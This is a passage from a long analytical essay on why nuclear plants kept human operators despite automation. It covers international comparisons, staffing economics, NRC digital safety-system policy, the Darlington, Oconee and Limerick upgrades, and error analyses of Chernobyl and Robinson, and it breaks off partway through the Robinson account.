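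Many French units also let the grid operator's signal adjust their output automatically, within about 5% of full power either way. The crew decides whether the unit takes part. German plants could follow a remote signal too, and do so quickly. In a 1982 test at Grafenrheinfeld, a 1,345-megawatt reactor raised its output by 58% of full power at 5% a minute, which takes about 12 minutes. At the 1% or 2% a minute typical of US plants, the same rise would take half an hour to an hour. The NRC does not allow existing US plants to follow such a signal automatically.

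Reactors in France and Germany have done this for decades, so technology did not force the US restriction.

The control rooms of France's N4 reactors, at Chooz and Civaux, are more computerized than those of earlier plants. EDF, the national utility, designed them after studying Three Mile Island. An operator sits at a desk with three screens for controlling the plant, four for alarms and three touch screens for commands. The emergency procedures appear as flow charts. As the operator works through one, the computer compares his choices with the state of the plant and warns him if a condition he relied on has changed.

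The operator of a French N4 reactor can overrule the computer's guidance. This follows a basic IAEA principle that the human operator must remain "in final charge". A safety engineer also checks the plant's condition separately, much as a shift technical advisor does in the United States. If the computers fail, the crew can use a conventional panel to keep the plant at full power for a few hours and then shut it down. The N4 computers advise on decisions that German plants automated. The N4 project was slow and costly, partly because EDF had to replace the first control system it had chosen.

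### Japan and Korea

Japan's advanced boiling water reactor (ABWR), which first began commercial operation at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1996, automated much of the startup that US crews do by hand. Its computers withdraw the control rods, raise the pressure, and bring the turbine up to speed in a programmed sequence. Operators no longer move each rod or valve themselves, but the sequence stops at set points and continues only after an operator checks the plant and presses a button.

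The ABWR's control room has a large wall display that the whole crew can see and a compact desk with seven screens and 17 flat touch panels. The ABWR was the first Japanese reactor with computers in its safety systems. The safety systems have four separate divisions, and any two can scram the reactor. The designers wired the manual scram switch directly, bypassing the computers, so that a software fault couldn't disable it.

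South Korea's APR1400 is a more recent example. The first entered commercial operation at Shin Kori in 2016, and the United Arab Emirates has four. The design is derived from Combustion Engineering's, and it too can drop selected control rods instead of scramming. Operators work at computer desks with electronic procedures and have a separate safety console as a backup. The designers aimed to give operators at least 30 minutes before they had to act in an accident. Even so, the standard control-room crew is five people: a shift supervisor, a shift technical advisor, and one operator each for the reactor, the turbine and the electrical systems.

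### The countries compared

The table gives typical arrangements. The times are not strictly comparable, because some countries count from the start of the accident and others from the first clear alarm.

| Country and design | What is automatic, beyond scram and emergency cooling | Time before an accident needs manual action | Control-room crew | Who approves operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
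| United States, Westinghouse | Steady operation; most of startup is manual | Judged case by case, often 10 minutes or more | Two licensed people in the room and two more on site, for one running reactor | NRC, individually |
| Germany, last plants (closed 2023) | Limitation system; fast load changes | 30 minutes | Shift supervisor, deputy and reactor operators | Employer and state regulator, individually |
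| Canada, CANDU | Nearly all power control; turbine run-up; refuelling machines | 15 minutes at older plants, 30 in rules for new ones | An authorized operator for each reactor, and supervisors | National regulator, individually |
| France, N4 | Load changes, including on a grid signal | 30 minutes in the later EPR design | Usually two operators, a supervisor, and a safety engineer available | Employer |
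| Japan, ABWR | Startup sequences, with pauses for approval | About 10 minutes | Shift supervisor and several operators | Employer; supervisors must meet a national standard |
| South Korea, APR1400 | Power control; selective rod drop | 30 minutes | Five | National regulator, individually |

The difference in scram rates between US and Japanese reactors in the mid-1980s is weak evidence that automation made plants much safer or more reliable. US reactors averaged about five unplanned scrams a year each, while Japanese reactors averaged well under one. But the Japanese plants mostly had conventional controls, because the ABWR was still ten years away. Their long annual inspections and heavy preventive maintenance are a more likely explanation for the lower rate.

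The American record supports the same conclusion. By 2007–2012, US plants had fallen to about 0.7 scrams per reactor a year, according to counts by Quinn and colleagues. They had improved maintenance and replaced some unreliable control equipment, but they had not adopted German-style limitation systems or automated their startups. Plants could therefore get much of the benefit expected from limitation systems without installing them.

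Scram rates are hard to compare between countries for other reasons too. A fault that scrams an American plant may only make a German plant drop a few rods and stay on the grid, so the German rate would be lower even with identical pumps and crews. French reactors change power more often than others, which gives them more chances to go wrong. A scram is also usually a safe response to a fault, and a country with few scrams may have reliable plants or may have set its scram limits further from normal operation.

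Counts of operator errors are even less useful. Automatic action removes some chances for operators to make mistakes but creates new ones for designers and maintenance workers, and countries classify and report these mistakes differently. Some laboratory studies suggest that automatic action may also leave operators with less practice. A fair comparison would need similar reactors with different levels of automation and the same rules for reporting errors, and none exists.

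The IAEA offers a plausible reason why the differences are hard to see. It says the division of work between people and machines has "a rather flat optimum". People are flexible, modern control systems are capable, and many tasks suit either, so a plant can automate somewhat more or less without getting much better or worse.

Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada have never operated nuclear submarines, and French operators do not hold individual government licences, yet all five countries kept people in the control room. A country can therefore keep its crews without a nuclear navy or American-style licences. The most automated plants also kept their crews, so a low level of automation is not necessary either.

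These six decisions were not independent, however. The French and German pressurized water reactors developed from Westinghouse designs, Japan's boiling water reactors from General Electric's, and South Korea's reactors from Combustion Engineering's. The countries' regulators read the same accident reports and helped write the same international standards. If the United States kept operators partly out of habit, the other countries may have inherited that habit.

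Some of the engineers who most favoured automation expected crews to shrink. The IAEA guidebook predicted in 1999 that future control rooms would resemble a one-person cockpit, and that remote grid controllers might adjust the output directly. It said plants would still train their operators intensively for very improbable accidents, and would give the one operator company "for social reasons".

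## Why utilities had little to gain from automating

The IAEA expected control rooms to need only one person, but that change would have saved a large US plant very little money. Licensed operators account for about 3% of the cost of running such a plant, and one day's unplanned shutdown can cost more than staffing a control-room post for a year. According to the economic explanation, utilities kept their crews because replacing them was not worth the expense and risk.

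### Where the money goes

Construction is the largest cost of a new reactor, but most US owners paid it off long ago. *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), a report by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, puts their remaining costs in 2023 at an average of $31.76 per megawatt-hour, excluding interest, property taxes and profit. Operating costs made up $19.38 of this, capital spending $7.06 and fuel $5.32. Labour cost the industry nearly $10.5 billion, or almost $14 per megawatt-hour, more than fuel and capital spending combined.

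Most of these costs stay the same whether or not the reactor is running, so an owner makes the most money by running at full power all the time. US plants have averaged more than 90% of their maximum output since 1999, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026). Automatic load changes, which are valuable in France, would therefore have earned most US plants little. Automating startup would have saved some work once or twice a year for a crew that was on shift anyway.

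About 3,600 people hold active licences to operate US power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*. The country has 94 reactors at 54 sites, so the average is 38 licence holders per reactor, or 67 per site. A site with one or two reactors needs 22 to 38 people to cover the minimum crew. The site average is well above that, partly because some managers and instructors also hold licences.

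*Process for Significant Nuclear Work Function Innovation Based on Integrated Operations Concepts* (Remer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, describes a typical site with two 1,000-megawatt reactors, about 842 staff and labour costs of $146 million a year, or $174,000 per person. At that rate, the country's 3,600 licence holders cost about 80 cents per megawatt-hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a higher count of 5,760 reactor operators, probably because it includes some without a licence. Even that many would cost only about $1.30 per megawatt-hour, or 4% of the total.

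### The cost of one post

Filling one post around the clock takes about 5.3 people. Reactor operators earned an average of $121,380 in May 2025, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes federal wage data. Benefits, payroll taxes and training add to this, so Idaho's average of $174,000 per person is a reasonable estimate of the full cost. At that rate, one post costs about $920,000 a year.

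| | 1,000-megawatt plant | 5-megawatt microreactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output, as a share of the maximum | 93% | 95% (assumed) |
| Megawatt-hours a year | 8.15 million | 41,600 |
| Cost of one post, per megawatt-hour | $0.11 | $22 |
| Cost of four posts, per megawatt-hour | $0.47 | $92 |

Staffing the minimum crew's four posts adds about 1% to the cost of electricity at a large plant. At the microreactor, staffing them would cost more than twice the average single-reactor plant's total generating cost per unit of electricity.

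A shutdown is far more expensive for a large plant. According to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), a typical plant makes about $120,000 in profit from each additional hour of operation. That equals the value of an hour's output from two 1,000-megawatt reactors at $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical wholesale price at the time. At that price, one such reactor loses about $1.4 million for each day it is shut down, or $720,000 if the price is half as high. An operator post costs as much per year as 15 hours of lost output at $60. The owner may also have to buy replacement power to meet its contracts, often for more than its customers are paying.

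An owner who replaced an operator post with a machine would lose money if the machine caused even one extra day of shutdown a year.

By these figures, automation could also pay without cutting staff if it prevented enough shutdowns. If each scram costs two days of output, preventing the quarter of scrams that Quinn and colleagues thought avoidable would have been worth about $500,000 a year per reactor at the 2007–2012 scram rate. In the mid-1980s, when reactors scrammed about five times a year, preventing the same share would have been worth $3.6 million at the same price. Better automation would have been most valuable then, but state price regulation gave owners little reason to pursue it.

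### Who paid for the operators

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every US power reactor. Under cost-of-service regulation, a state commission added up a utility's approved expenses, allowed it a return on the money it had invested, and set electricity prices to cover both, so customers paid for approved labour costs. A utility that cut its costs kept the savings only until the commission next reviewed its prices, as Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram explain in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (2007). A utility that eliminated one post two years before a review would keep about $1.8 million, and customers would get the savings after that.

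Utilities could recover wages from customers but earned no return on them, so they didn't try hard to save on wages. They did earn a return on equipment, so replacing people with machines could have increased their profits. They probably held back from automating because a commission could refuse to let them charge customers for a failed project, and the NRC might be slow to approve the new equipment.

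These incentives changed as many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The new owners could keep any savings but also bore the cost of shutdowns. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the resulting mergers were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter.

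Running a 1,000-megawatt reactor for an extra 10% of the year is worth about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Eliminating all 22 people needed for the minimum crew would save less than $4 million. Owners who wanted higher profits had good reason to reduce outages first.

There is little evidence that competition led nuclear plant owners to replace staff with machines. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram found that power plants in states that restructured their markets cut labour and other non-fuel expenses by 3% to 5% compared with other investor-owned plants, but their study was not about nuclear plants. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, nuclear plants selling into competitive markets had operating costs of $19.48 per megawatt-hour in 2023, almost the same as the $19.31 at regulated plants. The competitive plants spent much less on capital, $3.72 per megawatt-hour against $9.63. The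 two groups differ in other ways, so these averages can't isolate the effect of competition, but they don't suggest that owners were buying expensive automation to save on labour.

Hausman (2014) found that plants sold to competitive owners had, if anything, fewer fires, malfunctions and serious enforcement actions after the sales, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise. She suggests that owners improved maintenance and management because safety problems can lead to long shutdowns. She warns that this incentive depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, and that it may fail at a plant that is about to close anyway.

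### Which jobs the cost-cutters wanted

Cheap natural gas and subsidized wind and solar power later put nuclear plants under serious financial pressure, and the industry began a cost-cutting programme called Delivering the Nuclear Promise. Between 2012 and 2023, the average cost of generation fell by 40% after inflation, and operating costs fell by a third. The programme was responsible for only part of these reductions. Capital spending halved largely because plants had finished upgrades to extend their operation, raise output and meet the safety rules that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident.

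Plants made these savings while the minimum crew stayed the same. Labour's share of operating costs has also changed little since 2014, so there was no broad shift from people to machines.

Idaho National Laboratory has proposed going much further. Its programme, Integrated Operations for Nuclear, borrows from offshore oil companies, which moved experts ashore and had them support several platforms remotely. The aim is to reduce existing plants' expenses by 30% with technology they could install within three to five years, according to Nuclear News' *INL researchers develop strategies to keep today's nuclear power fleet profitable* (2022). Remer and colleagues' plan would reduce the staff of their two-reactor site from 842 to 475. These are its targets:

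| Function | Labour cost now, $ million a year | Planned cut | Saving, $ million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | 43.0 | 35% | 15.1 |
| Operations | 22.0 | 20% | 4.4 |
| Security | 20.4 | 50% | 10.2 |
| Engineering | 18.5 | 50% | 9.3 |
| Training | 8.0 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Everything else | 34.4 | 50% | 17.0 |
| Total | 146.3 | 42% | 60.7 |

The plan would cut operations, which includes the control-room crew, by the smallest percentage of the five largest functions. It would eliminate 51 posts by reducing management and another 39 in security. Automatic sampling would replace six chemistry technicians, and contractors would take over the work of 12 engineers. A digital control room would save 25 posts, but these are spread across operations, engineering, maintenance and regulatory compliance. Operators who weren't needed at the controls could do other work and remain available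 for emergencies.

The digital equipment is also the hardest part of the plan to justify on cost. A digital safety system for the site would cost $180 million, and at the study's 9.6% interest rate, interest on that system alone would be $17 million a year. All the plan's savings from digital controls, including fewer tests and cheaper spare parts, come to about $9 million a year. Even at half the price, interest and upkeep would use up the savings. The system might also prevent some shutdowns, which this comparison leaves out, but the plan's management cuts would save almost as much without any new technology.

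The plan as a whole is only a little more attractive. It requires an investment of $410 million, with interest of about $39 million a year, and the new technology would cost another $17 million a year to run. That leaves about $5 million a year of the labour savings to repay the investment, plus some savings on materials and contracts. The cost estimates are rough and could be twice or half the true figure. *Integrated Operations for Nuclear Business Operation Model Analysis and Industry Validation* (2022), a follow-up study, examined five of the proposed measures and estimated a 60% chance that together they would pay off. The study describes this result as encouraging, but a cautious utility might disagree.

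Remer and colleagues give other reasons why utilities avoided large control-room upgrades. Utilities would have to rewrite procedures and change training programmes in which they had already invested heavily, and operators who knew the old panels well might make mistakes on new ones.

### If operators were cheap, why complain?

Utilities did complain about the rules on operators, but owners of large plants objected mainly to degree requirements, federal training rules, frequent examinations and the separate shift technical advisor. The size of the minimum crew seems to have bothered them less, and in the 1990s plants often had more people on shift than the minimum.

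Asking for a rule change also costs much less than automating a plant. A separate advisor on every shift would cost about $1 million a year at today's rates. A utility could sensibly lobby to save that much and still refuse to spend $100 million on new controls. Cutting one post at each of the country's 94 reactors would save the industry more than $80 million a year, which is enough to interest a trade association.

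A licensing rule can also cost a utility more than operators' wages suggest. New operators take a long time to train, and a plant can't legally keep running for long without its minimum crew. If an examination rule drives a few experienced operators to resign, the revenue at risk may be far greater than their salaries.

Automation saves wages only when it eliminates a whole post. A machine that did 80% of an operator's work would have saved a utility almost nothing, because the staffing rules still required the operator to be there. The weak financial incentive was therefore partly a result of the law, and evidence from US nuclear plants alone can't show whether utilities would have automated more if the rules had allowed smaller crews.

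Coal and hydroelectric plants, where federal law does not require licensed operators, give a rough idea of how utilities would have staffed nuclear control rooms under looser rules. Owners run many hydroelectric plants remotely with nobody on site, but they have generally kept operators in the control rooms of large coal plants, which are complicated and expensive to shut down unexpectedly. A large nuclear plant is more like a large coal plant than a hydroelectric one, and it also has decay heat to remove. Its owner would probably have cut a post or two, or shared more operators between reactors, but kept the control room staffed.

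If cost is an important reason crews stayed, the pressure to remove them should be greatest where each post adds most to the price of electricity. The strongest objections to the staffing table have come from designers of small reactors, which roughly fits that expectation.

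## Why digital control was slow to win approval

Owners who wanted to replace old controls with computers could wait years for permission. Regulators worried mainly that one software error could disable every channel of a protection system at once, and nobody could say how likely that was. This concern delayed new equipment, but it explains less well why the crews stayed, because the best-known projects mostly replaced one automatic system with another. In the United States, it also gave operators the extra job of acting as a backup in case the software failed.

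### Why four channels can fail as one

Suppose a protection system has four channels and scrams the reactor when any two trip. It will fail to scram only if at least three channels fail. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is about 4 × (1/1,000)³, or 4 in a billion, because there are four ways to pick three failed channels.

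If 1% of a channel's failures come from a mistake in a program that all four channels run, the chance that all four fail together rises 2,500-fold, to 1 in 100,000. Four more channels running the same program would not help. A separate back-up that works 99 times out of 100 and doesn't share the mistake would reduce the chance to 1 in 10 million.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Daniel Dorman, then the NRC's top staff official, told the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022) that there was too little experience to reliably quantify shared digital failures.

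Analogue equipment can have shared faults too, such as a badly designed relay in every channel. But Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* says that shared hardware failures are often spread out over time. A technician may therefore find the first bad relay before the others fail. A software mistake stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and then every copy that receives those inputs goes wrong at the same moment.

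Testing can't rule out software errors. An analogue circuit that responds correctly to two nearby readings will usually respond correctly to those in between, but a program may not, so testers would have to try every combination of readings. Ten measurements with 1,000 possible values each can combine in 10³⁰ ways, which would take about 30 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second. Testers can instead try a sample of realistic emergencies, but they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies.

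Having different people write a different program for each channel helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

### What the NRC required

Dorman traces concern about shared failures in protection systems to the mid-1960s, before those systems used software. The NRC's mid-1980s rules for a reactor that fails to scram already required back-up equipment different from the normal protection system.

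In 1993 the commissioners adopted a four-point policy for digital systems, which the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* reproduces. An applicant had to look for shared failures that could defeat the system and work through every event in the plant's safety analysis as if those failures had occurred. If a failure would disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of doing the job. The plant also needed displays and controls in the main control room, independent of the safety computers, so that operators could start the most important safety functions by hand.

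The commissioners set less strict requirements than their staff had proposed. They allowed realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, did not require the manual controls to meet the standards for safety equipment, and treated direct wiring of those controls as case-by-case guidance.

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) gave the NRC a way to carry out these analyses. Engineers divide the system into blocks, assume that all blocks of the same kind fail together, and check whether the remaining equipment can handle each accident.

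A National Academies committee that reviewed the NRC's approach in 1997 agreed that the agency should assume shared software failures could happen. The committee doubted that using different programming languages or design teams would make programs fail independently. It had more confidence in systems that do different jobs, such as one that responds to pressure and another that responds to temperature.

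The NRC turned the policy into instructions for its reviewers, Branch Technical Position 7-19, which it has revised repeatedly. By 2022 the instructions let a plant owner argue, without calculating a probability, that a shared failure in equipment of low importance to safety was unlikely enough to ignore.

That year the staff asked to relax the policy for important equipment too. Under the proposal, an owner could leave out a separate automatic back-up by showing that a shared failure would add little risk, using a pessimistic estimate of the failure's probability. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted similar flexibility for the manual controls. The staff refused because, as Dorman explained, a crew without independent controls could not operate the critical safety functions by hand if the software failed.

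The commissioners gave the industry part of what it wanted. The policy they approved on 25 May 2023 still normally requires manual controls, but an applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*). The NRC updated its instructions to reviewers in *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). The policy change could matter most for small reactors whose designers don't want a conventional control room.

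### Darlington's shutdown software

Canada's CANDU plants had used computers to control reactor power since the 1970s, but software that decided when to shut down a reactor got much closer scrutiny. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994), the utility Ontario Hydro decided in 1982, with the regulator's agreement, to have computers make all the decisions for Darlington's two shutdown systems. One system drops rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons.

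The programs were small by modern standards. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* counts 7,000 lines in one programming language and 13,000 in another. The designers made the two systems different to reduce the risk that both would contain the same mistake. The regulator raised concerns in 1987, and by the end of the decade the plant was ready to run, but the regulator would not yet approve its software.

The regulator turned to the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed checking the code mathematically. Engineers wrote tables that set out what each shutdown system should do. Analysts then made tables from the code showing what each part of the program did, and a separate team compared the two sets. For example, the tables would not match if the engineers specified a shutdown at or above a pressure limit but the code triggered one only above it.

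Darlington received a conditional licence in 1990. The regulator was satisfied that the software was safe, but it allowed no changes to it and ordered a redesign, because even a small change might have required checking all the software again. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, call the licensing delay "extremely costly" for a plant that was otherwise ready.

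For the redesign, engineers wrote precise requirements at the start, checked the work in smaller steps, and kept the parts most likely to change separate. The regulator examined a sample that the developers couldn't predict. Wassyng and colleagues consider this approach very successful, but they aren't neutral, since they describe it as partly their own. Darlington's experience suggests that much of the cost came from waiting until the software was finished to try to prove it was safe.

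### Oconee and Limerick

Oconee in South Carolina, which has three Babcock & Wilcox reactors, was the first US plant to replace its whole reactor protection system with a digital one. Its owner, Duke Energy, applied to the NRC in 2005, withdrew the application, and submitted a new one in January 2008. The NRC approved it two years later, and Duke installed the equipment between 2011 and 2013. Duke also added separate automatic back-ups for emergency injection, which shows that a diverse back-up does not have to be a human operator.

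Other owners were slow to follow. Limerick in Pennsylvania, which has two boiling water reactors, started its project about a decade later. Westinghouse announced the contract in October 2021 (Westinghouse, 2021), and the owner, now called Constellation, applied to the NRC in September 2022. The NRC approved the application on 2 January 2026, after more than three years and 30 supplements. Constellation caused some of the delay by putting confidential information in the public part of the application, which it had to resubmit in 2023.

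The NRC (2026) announced that Limerick is the first operating US plant allowed to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. The project covers more than the protection system and costs $167 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved*.

Combining the systems made shared failures a bigger concern. Constellation had to assume that the main protection software failed completely during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and show that other equipment and the operators could cope. Where its analysis relied on operators to start safety equipment, Constellation found that they would have at least ten minutes to do so. It also considered ten cases in which the software started or isolated equipment by mistake, all of which would involve some operator action.

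A second digital system, on a different computer platform, will back up the first. Both systems send commands to pumps and valves through the same electronic modules, so a fault shared by those modules could disable both systems, and the NRC had to review the modules separately. The manual scram buttons bypass the software, according to the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

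Installation is to take place in phases, with the digital control rooms going in during refuelling outages, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. While the new design was unfinished, Constellation gave up some flexibility in how long it may take to repair faulty equipment, and in July 2026 it applied to restore that flexibility. Under Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), the change would take effect at each reactor within 180 days after the outage in which its new system is installed.

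### Replacing a machine or replacing a decision

A plant can install software without taking any decisions away from its operators. At Darlington and Oconee, computers took over work of a kind that automatic equipment already did at other plants or at the same plant. Limerick's upgrade is more varied:

| Task at Limerick | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting an unsafe condition and scramming | Analogue equipment | Software, duplicating the old functions |
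| Scramming by hand | Operator | Operator, through a circuit that bypasses the software |
| Cutting feedwater if the reactor fails to scram | Automatic | Operator, following emergency procedures |
| Comparing channels and testing their logic | Largely staff, at set intervals | Largely software, continuously |
| Some actions outside the control room | Field operator, on instructions from the control room | Control-room operator, at a screen |
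| Minimum crew | Set by the plant's licence | Unchanged |

The feedwater change moved the decision to cut feedwater from an automatic system to the operators. Cutting feedwater helps to reduce power in a reactor that hasn't scrammed, but it does harm if the reactor is also losing water. The NRC accepted that operators were better placed to decide when to cut it.

Computers took over some human work, mainly routine testing. Some tasks that used to take hours now take minutes, because operators no longer have to send someone into the plant. None of this eliminated a control-room post. In nine simulated scenarios with the new controls, a minimum crew completed the important actions in time, and Constellation did not ask for a smaller crew.

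Distrust of software therefore explains why safety equipment stayed analogue better than it explains why people stayed in the control room. The 1993 policy assumed that someone would be there to use the manual controls, which gave owners another reason to keep a crew. But a plant could meet much of the policy with automatic back-ups, as Oconee did.

### The price of waiting

The industry argues that slow approval has made plants less safe. Manufacturers stopped making many analogue parts long ago, so owners have to search for spares, repair old circuit boards or pay someone to copy them. Analogue protection systems also need frequent manual testing, which can contribute to scrams. Software that checks itself would make many of those tests unnecessary.

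Researchers who favour digital control blame both the technology and the licensing process for the delay. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues call shared software failure an obstacle to approval. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, also cite slow licensing. Other countries adopted digital systems sooner. France put computers in its reactor protection systems in the 1980s, and Britain's Sizewell B started up in 1995 with a computer-based protection system and a second one that used no software.

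The NRC's staff agree that digital equipment can be more reliable and safer, but one kind of failure worries them more in digital equipment than in analogue. They also say that applicants had used the existing policy successfully. The NRC notes that owners could make smaller digital upgrades under existing rules.

The industry's complaint about the NRC is fair in the case of Limerick, where the review took longer than many owners would want to wait. But the NRC approved Oconee's upgrade in 2010, and more owners would probably have followed in the next decade if regulation had been the only obstacle. Large upgrades were also expensive and saved little money. A slow, unpredictable review made them even less attractive, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the NRC caused.

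### Hackers and artificial intelligence

Analogue circuits have no software for an attacker to change. In January 2003 the Slammer computer worm got into the network at Davis-Besse and disabled the safety parameter display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the worm did not affect the analogue protection equipment. In 2009 the NRC formally required power plants to protect against cyber attacks.

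At Limerick, the NRC reviewed precautions such as locked cabinets, door alarms and key switches that control changes to the software. Nuclear Engineering International lists "cyber resilience" among the project's benefits. The new system may be more resistant to hacking than older digital equipment, but it is hard to see how it could be more resistant than circuits that contain no software. The risk of hacking is a good reason to isolate safety computers from outside networks, and a stronger objection to running a reactor remotely than to replacing old equipment inside the plant.

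Artificial intelligence makes it even harder to prove that software is safe. Four copies of the same trained model share all its mistakes, and engineers can't check a large neural network line by line against a table of requirements, the way they checked the software at Darlington. In 2024 the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute review of gaps in the agency's regulatory guidance on artificial intelligence. One gap was that some of the guidance assumes a person will perform an action.

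The same year, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that distinguish uses of artificial intelligence by how much the system does on its own and how serious a failure would be. A program that helps engineers search maintenance records needs much less supporting evidence than one that decides when to scram a reactor. Learned controllers for microreactors would fall between the two if a conventional protection system could override them.

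## Whether operators cause accidents or stop them

By most counts, human error contributes to three-quarters or more of significant events at nuclear plants. These counts include errors by designers, maintenance workers and managers, which automating the control room would not remove, and they omit most of the occasions when an operator corrected a problem. Both flaws weaken the argument, made by some advocates of automation, that such figures are a reason to remove operators. Individual accidents are more informative because one can ask what an automatic system would have done with the same broken equipment.

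### What the error counts include

The US Department of Energy's handbook on human performance, DOE (2009), attributes about 80% of events at hazardous facilities to human error. It attributes 70% of those errors to weaknesses in the organization and 30% to individual mistakes, so individual mistakes would account for only about 24% of events. For nuclear power, the handbook cites a finding by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that human error caused three of every four significant events between 1995 and 1999.

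A more detailed study is the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, which a national laboratory in Idaho completed in 2001. The researchers started with 48 events, nearly all from 1992 to 1997, in which the chance of core damage exceeded 1 in 100,000. They dropped 11 in which people played no direct part. In the other 37 they found 270 errors, some latent and some active. Latent errors came before the event and stayed hidden until it began, while active errors set off the event or occurred during the response.

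| Kind of error | Latent | Active | Share of the 37 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 81% |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 76% |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 38% |
| Failure to correct known problems | 33 | 0 | 41% |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 30% |
| Total | 220 | 50 | |

Operations staff made 41 of the 270 errors, or 15%, through active errors. The category includes unlicensed operators, so the licensed crew's share is probably smaller. In the riskiest event, at Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1996, ice interfered with the plant's cooling water. Operators made some mistakes, but engineers had designed the warming lines poorly, the company had not acted on industry warnings, and maintenance workers had badly packed a seal on an emergency pump.

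The study's method may overstate how much people were to blame. The researchers treated a component's failure as entirely human if, for example, poor maintenance or the staff's technical knowledge had affected its likelihood, and few failures would fall outside that rule. The resulting averages are of little use for judging operators, and they are also inconsistent. The summary puts the average human contribution to the added risk at 62%, but the 23 figures in the study's own table average 92%, and 19 of them are 100%.

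Chinese plants show a similar pattern. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, examined 190 reports from 2007 to 2020 and found active errors in 53% of events and latent errors in 92%.

### The successes that leave no report

Event reports, like the scram reports that Quinn and colleagues counted, mostly leave out faults that an operator corrected in time. Those faults may appear only as a line in the logbook.

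The human-error rate, the share of reportable events that involve crew error, does not measure how well a crew corrects faults. Suppose a plant has 100 faults in a few years. Its crew corrects 95, the other five become reportable events, and investigators find crew errors in four of them, so the human-error rate is 80%. The rate would also be 80% at a plant with a much worse crew that corrected only 50 of 100 faults and made errors in 40 of the other 50.

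The Idaho researchers knew about this problem. They deliberately left out the benefits of human performance, and pointed out that operating crews had ended every event in the study. That doesn't mean every reactor would have melted down without its crew. Automatic controls also correct small disturbances all day without anyone writing a report, so event counts can't show whether people or machines do better.

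### Chernobyl and Robinson

On 26 April 1986 the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, tested whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level planned for the test. To hold it at 200 megawatts of heat, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, leaving less in reserve than the rules allowed. They had also switched off several automatic protections.

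This type of reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods began moving into the core. Graphite sections attached to the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. Power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

The Chernobyl operators broke rules, but they did not know that a scram could raise the power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983. The main panel did not show how much control-rod reserve remained, and a computer took several minutes to calculate it. In 1986 the IAEA's expert advisers mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

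An automatic shutdown triggered by a low reserve of control rods would probably have prevented the Chernobyl explosion if it had acted early enough and the crew could not have switched it off. But by the last minute, an automatic shutdown would have inserted the same badly designed rods. Better rods would have made the crew's violations much less dangerous.

On 28 March 2010, a cable failed and caught fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. The reactor shut down automatically, but valves that had lost power let steam keep flowing, which cooled the reactor too fast. The operators thought the cooling matched what they had seen in simulator training. The cooling stopped after 33 minutes only because an instrument supply happened to fail, which closed the main steam valves, according to the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010).

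Meanwhile a valve had closed and cut off one of the two cooling sources for the seals on the reactor coolant pumps. If both sources fail, the seals can overheat and leak coolant. The plant's simulator did not reproduce this closure, and the crew took 39 minutes to notice it. They reopened the valve six minutes before the other source ran out.

That source's tank emptied. Automatic equipment should have switched the pumps to a larger tank, but workers had modified its circuit incorrectly. An operator tried to switch the pumps by hand but made an error, which the shift technical advisor caught.

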